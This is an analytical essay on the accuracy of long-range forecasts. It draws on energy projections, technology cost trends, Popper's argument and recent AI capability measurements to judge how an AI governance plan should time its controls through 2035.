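Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late, so planners cannot correct for these errors by shifting every milestone in the same direction. Bringing every milestone forward by a few years, for example, would help with some and make others premature.

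### Energy use in 2000

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, many American forecasters predicted how much energy the country would use in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares dozens of these forecasts, drawn from a Department of Energy review, with actual use. The country used 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost every forecaster had considered such a low figure implausible.

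The forecasters missed how far businesses and households could cut waste when fuel became expensive. Craig and colleagues add that the forecasters systematically underestimated their uncertainty. The forecasts in the review varied enormously, but nearly all were too high, so even a planner who had allowed for their full range would barely have covered the actual outcome.

Some forecasters had an interest in what they predicted. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected steep growth in electricity demand, partly to make the case for nuclear power stations, and assumed that the stations would become cheaper. Demand grew much more slowly after the oil shocks, costs did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s orders for new stations had stopped. The commission had also extended a trend, as Albright recommends.

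More recent projections have gone wrong in similar ways. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range energy outlooks, and its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares editions since 2005 with what happened. Those editions overestimated total energy use and coal use, underestimated wind and solar power, and missed the boom in shale gas, which engineers had learned to extract far more cheaply from about 2008. In some years the country produced more gas than even the EIA's high-supply case had projected. Nuclear output stayed fairly close to the projections. So did electricity prices, although gas and coal turned out cheaper than projected, which suggests that some of the errors cancelled out.

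In its main projection, the EIA assumes that governments leave current laws unchanged and let temporary measures expire. It doesn't claim to predict what will happen. The projections were wrong partly because Congress kept renewing the tax credits for wind and solar power, and because new rules on appliances and vehicles reduced energy use.

Forecasts can change what people do, which makes it harder to say what a failed forecast proves. Craig and colleagues note that a warning can lead people to avoid the problem, in which case the forecast was useful because it helped prevent what it predicted. If someone forecasts an AI disaster in 2034 and governments prevent it with a treaty in 2031, a later scorer will count the forecast as wrong.

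### Why two fair judges can disagree

In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed the record of long-range forecasts to help Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, decide how far to trust them. He concluded that the record was difficult to learn much from. The studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti all had many of the problems he listed, the most basic being vague wording.

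One of his examples is a forecast from 1964 that a "central data storage facility with wide access", for looking up information, would be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. Suppose two careful judges mark it. The first thinks "wide access" means access for thousands of people. Researchers at many institutions were using computer networks to reach distant data well before 1991, so she marks the forecast as right and on time. The second thinks it means access for the general public. Households started to go online in large numbers only later in the 1990s, so he marks the forecast as right in substance but late, which means giving it nothing under a strict rule about dates. He might add that the internet has no central facility, so the forecast was wrong altogether. Neither judge has made a mistake, and nobody can ask the forecasters what they meant.

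Even forecasts that give numbers can be ambiguous. Muehlhauser counts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 among those precise enough to judge, but anyone scoring it would have to decide whether it meant new cars or all cars on the road, many of them older and less efficient.

The example plan has the same weakness. Its second milestone is "a system by which major powers verify each other's AI development" by the end of 2031. If the US and China admitted inspectors only to the data centres each chose to declare, one government could say the milestone had been reached and another could deny it. The milestone would need to specify which sites count and who may enter them.

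Most old forecasts also came without probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result for someone who was 90 per cent sure of each, but a good one for someone who was 50 per cent sure. We often can't tell how hard the questions were either, and a forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Tetlock and colleagues could deal with both problems because they collected probabilities from the start and had simple rules to compare them with.

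Muehlhauser complains that most people who argue about long-range forecasting pick examples that suit them, with believers listing old predictions that look prescient now and doubters listing embarrassing failures. A similar selection can affect careful studies, because researchers can score only forecasts that somebody wrote down, dated and kept. When 2014 arrived, newspapers celebrated Isaac Asimov's predictions for that year, but forgotten forecasts get no such coverage.

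Hindsight also affects the people judging the forecasts. Kahn and Wiener expected cheap worldwide communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A panel that has lived with optical fibre and the internet will easily see both in that phrase and struggle to imagine other networks that would have fitted it equally well.

Open Philanthropy tried to improve on this by funding a new study, Mullins, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The study's analysts read every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen around a certain year, which produced odd verdicts in many cases. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

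### Can good short-range forecasters see thirty years ahead?

Evidence is much better for forecasts a few months ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting competition run by Tetlock and others, most questions closed within one to six months. The best participants, known as superforecasters, were still well above chance about 375 days before a question closed, and roughly as accurate then as at 125 days. Open Philanthropy considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. But the data cover only about a year, one-thirtieth of the span of a thirty-year plan.

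The study of borders gives a more direct test, because the same people made forecasts for different horizons. At five years their error was about a third lower than that of the rule based on true frequencies, but at 25 years they had lost much of that lead, and their error was only about an eighth lower. On nuclear weapons the experts kept their lead, so how far ahead experts can forecast with skill seems to depend on the subject.

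AI models now make forecasts too, and people may soon offer these to governments as a way around the limits of human forecasters. But no model has existed long enough for anyone to score its forecasts over 20 years. Testing a current model on questions from 1997 would not reliably measure its foresight, because it has learned from a great deal of text by people who already knew the answers. Beating human experts on questions about next spring would not show that a model can forecast decades ahead.

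Future researchers should have better evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. For its *Forecasting Our World in Data* tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked 20 professional forecasters and the public to predict measures of technology, development and social progress over the next century. The questions refer to published statistics, so judges should have less to argue about. The thirty-year results won't be known until the 2050s, too late to help anyone writing a plan now.

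### Which kinds of forecast have held up?

Forecasts of a general direction have done best. Kott and Perconti reassessed their 81 statements by asking only whether each had pointed to a line of research that had since advanced significantly and was still attracting investment. At least 72 (89 per cent) had, including some about weapons that did not yet exist. This test is lenient, since armies rarely abandon a whole line of research, but it is useful for someone deciding what to fund.

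Slow-moving quantities have also been fairly predictable. In 1980 forecasters expected the world's population to reach 6.35 billion by 2000, and it reached about 6.1 billion. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and birth rates usually change slowly. The nuclear forecasts had a similar advantage, because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that specialists can follow. The chip factories and power stations that AI depends on also take years to build, so a forecast of how many will exist in 2032 can draw on more evidence than a forecast of what will be invented by then.

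Predictions that a capability would exist have done well in computing and communications, but only moderately well in other fields. Predictions of when it would arrive have been poor, and few forecasters foresaw breaks in trends, such as a sudden turn to thrift or a cheap new way of extracting gas.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than those about technical change, and experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

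A plan for governing AI depends heavily on this weaker kind of forecast. To set a date for a verification treaty, planners have to guess what AI will be able to do, how frightened governments will be, and whether they will still be talking to each other. Plan A's deal in 2029 requires the American and Chinese governments to react to alarming AI by trusting each other's inspectors. Forecasters may well be right that such AI will arrive and still be wrong about how governments will react.

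## Why do forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens?

A small error in estimating the speed of AI progress barely affects a forecast for next year, but it can make a ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of thousands. A longer horizon also leaves more time for bad luck, for discoveries that nobody can describe yet, and for governments to react to the forecast itself.

### Small errors in a growth rate

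Suppose one forecaster thinks some measure of AI capability doubles every 4 months, and another thinks it doubles every 7. Researchers have measured rates close to both over different periods.

| Years ahead | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| 5 | 33,000-fold | 380-fold | 86 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion-fold | 145,000-fold | 7,400 |

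In ten years, a quantity would double 30 times at the faster rate and about 17 times at the slower one, and each extra doubling doubles the ratio between the two projections. Over thirty years that ratio would be about 400 billion, although few things keep doubling for that long.

Planners usually care more about when AI will reach a certain level, and errors in dates grow more slowly. Suppose states will badly need to verify each other's AI development once the measure has doubled 24 times. The first forecaster expects that in 2034 and the second in 2040. In the example plan, 2034 falls in the stabilisation phase and 2040 in the middle of institution-building. For a level 48 doublings away, the dates would be 2042 and 2054, so the gap would grow from 6 years to 12.

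### Random shocks add up

Both forecasters assumed a constant rate, but real technologies improve faster in some years than in others. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how much this variation affects forecasts. They collected costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Costs fell by about 2 per cent a year for milk and nearly 40 per cent a year for transistors.

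Their model is a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In the model, the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line after a shock. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 15 per cent more expensive one year, the forecaster has to start from that higher price the next year, and later shocks add to the effect of the first.

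She also has to estimate the drift from past data, and her estimate will be a little off. If she has m years of data and looks t years ahead, the average squared error of her forecast is proportional to

t + t²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and would remain even if she knew the drift exactly. The second comes from misjudging the drift, the same sort of mistake as confusing 4 months with 7. The table gives the formula's results for ten years of data.

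| Years ahead (t) | From shocks (t) | From misjudging the drift (t²/10) | Sum | Typical error compared with 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 | 4 |

On a logarithmic scale, the typical error is the square root of the sum, so it is four times as large at 30 years as at 5. With the yearly shocks that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels, a cost forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 after five years and about 5 after thirty. For transistors, which had larger shocks, the factors would be about 2 and 14. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks, which suggests that AI will be harder to forecast than slower-moving technologies.

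Thirty years of records instead of ten would reduce the typical error at 30 years by about 30 per cent, because the extra records shrink only the second term.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It treats all the technologies as following the same kind of random process, each with its own size of shock and its own constant drift, and it assumes that the shocks are normally distributed and independent from year to year. Independence turned out to be wrong. Good years tended to follow good years, and the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. Farmer and Lafond got a good fit once they allowed for this correlation. Their correction raises the expected error at every horizon but hardly changes the ratio of the error at 30 years to the error at 5, which becomes about 4.1.

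To test the model, Farmer and Lafond picked a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the costs that followed. They repeated this more than 6,000 times, and the errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted. The forecasts reached at most 20 years ahead, so a figure for 30 years is an extrapolation. They also chose their technologies by looking at the whole record, and a forecaster at the start of it could not have known which costs would fall. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Technology in general is therefore probably less predictable than their sample.

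One popular method predicts a technology's cost from the total amount produced, on the assumption that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with extrapolating the trend over time and finds that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Whatever moves a technology off its trend over time seems to upset the production-based forecast as well.

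### When a trend breaks

Some of the cost records contain clear breaks in trend, and the measured errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reasonable for polystyrene, one of the chemicals in their data, which has no role in the research that improves its production. But AI already helps its developers build better AI, and if that help becomes strong enough, the drift will depend on how far AI has already advanced.

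*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this would happen. It depends on the percentage rise in the rate of further improvement when AI algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. That percentage is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research.

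If the total is below 1 per cent, growth slows. At exactly 1 per cent, growth continues at a steady exponential rate, and above 1 per cent it speeds up by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the effect of past discoveries is 0.3 per cent and the effect through more capable AI is 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.8, so progress would slow unless companies kept adding researchers and chips. If AI then became a better research assistant and the second number rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate without any additions. A forecaster with only a chart of past progress could easily miss this change coming, because companies had been adding researchers and chips all along and the line looked steady.

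Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on an index of AI capability, from the research organisation Epoch AI, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The team sees signs that this figure is rising, but warns that both the data and the model are very uncertain. On this evidence, AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, but it might start to within the first few years of a thirty-year plan.

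The acceleration might also stop. AI may be able to do most research tasks but lack the judgement to choose which ideas to pursue, so progress would depend on a limited number of people. Experiments also use a lot of computing power, and developers could run short of chips, electricity, money or good training data. A forecaster who correctly predicted an acceleration for 2030 would still have to predict when one of these shortages would end it.

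Research can also speed up abruptly when scientists see how to divide up a problem. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) gives the example of the atomic bomb. In 1932 the American government could have spent 40 per cent of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. The basic science was missing, so nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and large teams could work on all of them at once. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, at a peak cost of roughly 0.4 per cent of national income.

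Levin and Maas call the period when money can buy rapid progress a *runway*. They ask whether one exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as humans in every kind of mental work. They consider three possibilities:

- Researchers still need some basic discoveries before they reach the runway.
- They have already reached it, perhaps without realising.
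- There is no runway, and one last discovery suddenly turns existing computers and software into AGI.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the first was most likely, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. AI companies now spend far more than that. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this suggests that investors think the runway is in view, but investors can be wrong. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what we would now call AGI, and misjudged how close it was.

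These possibilities give planners very different amounts of warning. A government watching for a runway might notice a jump in spending, or researchers agreeing on a list of problems left to solve. If AGI depends on one last discovery, there may be nothing to notice until AGI exists.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some forecasts were impossible as a matter of logic. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief, which he called historicism, that laws of history let us foretell society's future. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, gives his argument in five steps, which in simpler words are:

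1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history from which to make such predictions.
5. So historicism fails.

Few people who expect AI to transform the world would dispute the first step, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Popper defended it by pointing out that we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. Anyone who could fully describe a discovery that physicists will make in 2045 would already have made it. He accepted that this fell short of a proof, and later published what he considered a proper proof that no scientist or machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

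Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. It compares him to a professor who tells students that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam has any such questions. The objection defeats Popper's claim to have proved his point by logic, but it matters little to a planner, because the article accepts that people will probably keep making discoveries that nobody expected.

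Popper wrote that his argument ruled out predicting events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them, and that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay that criticises basing present decisions on the very distant future, cites him for the broader claim that nobody can predict humanity's long-term future.

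Even where knowledge matters, people can sometimes predict part of what is coming. At the start of the twentieth century, some people expected television without knowing how to build one. Rates of progress are even easier to predict. Using only past prices, and without describing any future improvements to solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that the panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes a stronger claim than Popper, that future innovations in goods and services are unpredictable even in principle. That claim is also compatible with forecasting how fast a cost will fall without predicting which innovations will lower it.

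Popper had a separate worry about rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished trends from scientific laws. Astronomers can use laws to predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that caused it, and society keeps changing those conditions. The breaks in Farmer and Lafond's records support his point, although most of their trends lasted long enough to be useful.

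So Popper's argument is strong against predicting what people will discover but much weaker against predicting how fast a familiar measure will improve. A plan for governing AI needs both kinds of prediction. Negotiators could use the rate of improvement to judge how soon they need a verification system. But to decide what inspectors should look for, they would have to know how developers will build AI when that verification system is in use, and drafters in 2026 can't write rules for methods nobody has thought of yet.

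Popper concluded that governments should not try to plan whole societies, because they would have to account for knowledge they could not yet have. He preferred that they pursue one specific goal at a time and correct any harmful side effects. He might have approved of the example plan's reporting treaty, but probably not of its attempt to lay out a settlement for 2046.

### Forecasts that change events

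A forecast about AI, unlike one about an eclipse, can lead people to bring the predicted event forward or delay it.

Levin and Maas describe how a forecast might start a race. As long as governments believe that no amount of money would get them AGI soon, they give up little by cooperating. If one of them decides that a huge project would succeed, it may assume that its rivals have reached the same conclusion and so start at once, even if it is unsure of the science. This could happen even if none of them wanted AGI for conquest. Even a mistaken report that AGI was five years away could therefore set off a race, which could then make the report come true.

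Levin and Maas recognise that their proposal, a shared set of measures of how close AGI is, could be dangerous for this reason. They still favour it because they think governments guessing in secret would be worse. That seems right if the measures show that AGI is far away, but it is less clear if they show that AGI is close, since a government could take that as a reason either to negotiate or to hurry.

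Plan A relies on its forecast for 2030 to persuade governments to act. The forecast applies only if they do nothing, so a treaty in 2029 would not prove it wrong.

Plans can have the same effect as forecasts. If governments announced in 2027 that they would pause all large training runs in 2029, companies would have a good reason to finish their biggest runs in 2028, and the announcement would speed up the development it was supposed to slow.

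These reactions matter more at long horizons because people have more time to react. A month is too short to build a data centre or ratify a treaty, but a forecast for 2055 leaves time for several races and several treaties. Forecasters can't solve this problem by becoming more accurate, because governments are more likely to act on a forecast from someone with a good record.

### What stays predictable for thirty years

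Planners can still expect large physical projects to be slow. Levin and Maas report that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took about 10 years to build and the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory took 19 years to develop. Equipment can also stay in use for decades, and the American government plans to operate its F-35 fighter for 60 years. Past development times are a less reliable guide in an emergency, because none of the big scientific projects had the urgency or the money of the Manhattan Project. If frightened governments wanted inspection equipment for data centres, they could probably get it much sooner than past projects suggest.

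Demographic forecasts are more dependable, as the 1980 projection of world population in 2000 showed. Planners can estimate how many people will be of working age in 2055, but not how many of them will have jobs.

Some incentives should also last. In 2055 governments will almost certainly still not want to fall behind their rivals, and companies will still want to make money. But the same motive can lead to different behaviour. In Levin and Maas's account, governments that are afraid of falling behind cooperate while AGI looks distant and race when it looks close. To predict what governments will do, planners therefore also need to know how close AGI will look.

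The need for certain institutions depends even less on the pace of AI. Whether progress is fast or slow, states will want to hear about serious accidents in other countries and will need people who can check what an AI system does. The forecaster who expects capability to double every 4 months and the one who expects it to double every 7 could both support the example plan's reporting treaty, though they would disagree about whether the end of 2028 was soon enough.

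## Is a 2026–2035 stabilisation period sensible when the pace of AI is uncertain?

A plan to finish AI controls by the end of 2035 makes sense only if dangerous AI is unlikely to arrive much sooner, or if finishing late would do little more harm than finishing early. In November 2026, some well-informed forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while others had recently given dates around the middle of the century. Planners can't settle that disagreement, but they can work out how much it should affect their choice of deadline.

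### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures AI progress by *task length*, which it calls a time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. A model with a two-hour task length at 50 per cent would succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

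METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. Both estimates used software and research tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours. This limited what METR could measure, because a model that passes nearly every task may be slightly or vastly more capable than the test can show.

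On 20 November 2026, METR published results that included much longer tasks than before, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

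The models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. METR had them design new evaluations of AI, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train AI on code and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

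Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that tests like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses Google's and OpenAI's published figures on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies. He estimates that Google's models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

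Such a gap might not give governments much time. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, AI's performance on real tasks would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. But this assumes that the length of real tasks AI can complete grows as fast as it does on METR's tasks, and Naam finds that it grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, but it concerns the work that matters most to forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

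A third kind of evidence came from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

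Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR ruled out extra computing power, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

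### How far apart are the forecasts?

Forecasters have different kinds of AI in mind, so their dates are only roughly comparable. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, including in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord gives his own forecast and that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026.

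| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | An automated coder: an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
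| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, cited by Ord | AI that can do all remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, in the sense of AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100 |

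The later dates all predate METR's report on Anthropic, and some of those forecasters may since have changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single influence on their own forecast. Their methods gave dates for the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods rely on Anthropic's figures or METR's interpretation of them, so a mistake there would affect more than one estimate.

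In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He says he had already expected most of what METR found, and he worries that others are now treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

AI researchers have been less certain still. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed thousands of them in 2022 and 2023 about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The predicted date moved about 30 per cent closer between the two surveys, but according to Ord, the 80 per cent intervals of the combined forecasts still ran from years to centuries.

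The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology and will transform the economy over decades, because hospitals, courts and firms take a long time to change how they work, however quickly laboratories invent things. Their argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is less useful for judging when governments will need controls, since one laboratory or one army could misuse an AI that hardly anyone else had adopted.

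### Earlier forecasts were wrong in both directions

In about five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from roughly 50 years away to roughly 5. Most forecasters had predicted it too late, at least by their own later judgment. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do 99 per cent of remote jobs was 2027. He then moved his dates later, and in 2026 he brought them forward again.

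His team's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in 2025 and depicts AI taking over AI research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. The scenario was too fast by that measure, but in November 2026 the same team concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

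In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Even their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. They now interpret METR's estimates as showing that speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

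These are some of the most careful public forecasts of AI, yet an important part of one was overturned within three months. Planners should be wary of rewriting a ten-year schedule around the latest forecast, including November's.

### When should the controls be ready?

The following illustrative model uses invented probabilities. "Dangerous AI" here means AI that could cause the sort of disaster the example plan's controls are meant to prevent. Suppose the chance that it has arrived is 10 per cent by the end of 2028, 30 per cent by the end of 2031, 50 per cent by the end of 2036 and 75 per cent by the end of 2050. The remaining 25 per cent covers arrival after 2050 and no arrival at all. This timeline is slower than the AI Futures Project's and somewhat faster than Ord's.

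If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches 46 per cent at the end of 2035. There would then be a 10 per cent chance that the example plan's reporting treaty comes too late, a 30 per cent chance that its verification system does and a 46 per cent chance that its binding authority does.

Whether those risks are acceptable depends on what it costs to be early. Suppose each year of being late costs *k* times as much as each year of being early. A government wonders whether to aim for a date one year later. If dangerous AI has already arrived by then, the extra year of waiting adds *k* to the cost. If it hasn't, the government has avoided a year of unnecessary controls and saves 1. With *p* for the probability that dangerous AI has arrived, waiting is worthwhile as long as

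k × p < 1 − p

The best date is the one at which the two sides are equal, which is when

p = 1/(1 + k)

Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how many newspapers to order, given the cost of running out and the cost of unsold copies.

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early (k) | Be ready when the probability reaches | Best date in this model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | End of 2028 |
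| 4 | 20% | Mid-2030 |
| 2 | 33% | Late 2032 |
| 1.2 | 45% | End of 2035 |
| 1 | 50% | End of 2036 |

A planner can also work backwards from a date to the value of *k* that would justify it. That value is 9 for the reporting treaty at the end of 2028, about 2.3 for verification in 2031, and about 1.2 for the authority in 2035. So anyone who accepts these probabilities and the 2035 date must believe that a year of dangerous AI without an authority is only about 20 per cent worse than a year of having an authority with nothing to do.

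Some difference between the milestones is reasonable. Opening an accident-reporting channel early has few drawbacks, and states would still use it for minor accidents. An authority that opens early might hold back useful AI for years, or serve the interests of whichever governments controlled it. The authority's *k* should be lower than the treaty's, but it is hard to see why it should be as low as 1.2.

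The model also shows that the more harmful it is to be late, the less two forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Ord need to agree about the most likely date. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast earlier in 2026 for AI at the level of top experts had a median of 2030 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival by 2027. Ord's own median was 2038, but he also gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival within about three years. If *k* is 9, their best dates are roughly 2027 and 2029, whereas if *k* is 1, they are eight years apart.

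Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts leave much less time. At the low end of their range, there is a 35 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. Someone who shared that view would want controls ready by the end of 2027, even with a *k* of 2.

### What the formula leaves out

The harm from delay doesn't really rise in a straight line. If dangerous AI caused a disaster as soon as it arrived, finishing a month late would be as bad as finishing ten years late. The expected harm from waiting another year would then depend on the chance that dangerous AI arrives in that year. In the illustrative model, that chance is about 6 to 9 per cent in every year from 2029 to 2036, if AI has not already arrived. A government that thought the disaster as bad as 20 years of unnecessary controls would lose by waiting in any of those years, so it should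 finish as soon as it could.

The harm from being late probably also depends on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI automates its own research early, further progress is likely to be faster, because software can improve itself more quickly than companies can build chip factories. Unprepared governments would then have less time to catch up if AI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2045. Accounting for this would move the best date earlier.

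The formula also assumes that a government can schedule readiness at will. If verification takes five years to negotiate and build, a government that starts now will finish around the end of 2031, even if the formula gives 2028. The example plan's date for verification might therefore be defensible as the earliest feasible date. In the meantime, governments could set up cruder checks, such as declarations of large data centres with occasional visits.

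Finally, the plan itself may delay dangerous AI or, by announcing a deadline, speed it up. The formula would therefore need a separate set of probabilities for each plan, and nobody has good estimates of how much a plan would change them.

### The same phase in three worlds

Forethought describes what the world might be like if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The example plan's first phase would go very differently in each scenario.

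If automation came by the end of 2027, the reporting treaty would still be a year away, verification four years away and the authority eight years away. No government would have missed a milestone, so governments could still report that the plan was on schedule. Forethought expects that one of today's leading American companies would build the AI, with no binding international agreement in place and government use of AI still limited. Rapid progress would also raise the risk of one company or government gaining overwhelming power.

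A plan could still help a little in that world if it had produced something by then. Draft treaty text, a list of officials to call and agreed procedures for halting a training run would be useful in an emergency. Forethought thinks detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. The example plan has no milestone for such emergency preparations before the end of 2028.

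The stabilisation phase fits best if AI can do its own research by 2035, but not much sooner. The reporting channel would by then have been running for seven years, and inspectors would have had four years of practice. The authority would open just as AI reached that point, although a delay of a year or two in ratifying it would make it too late.

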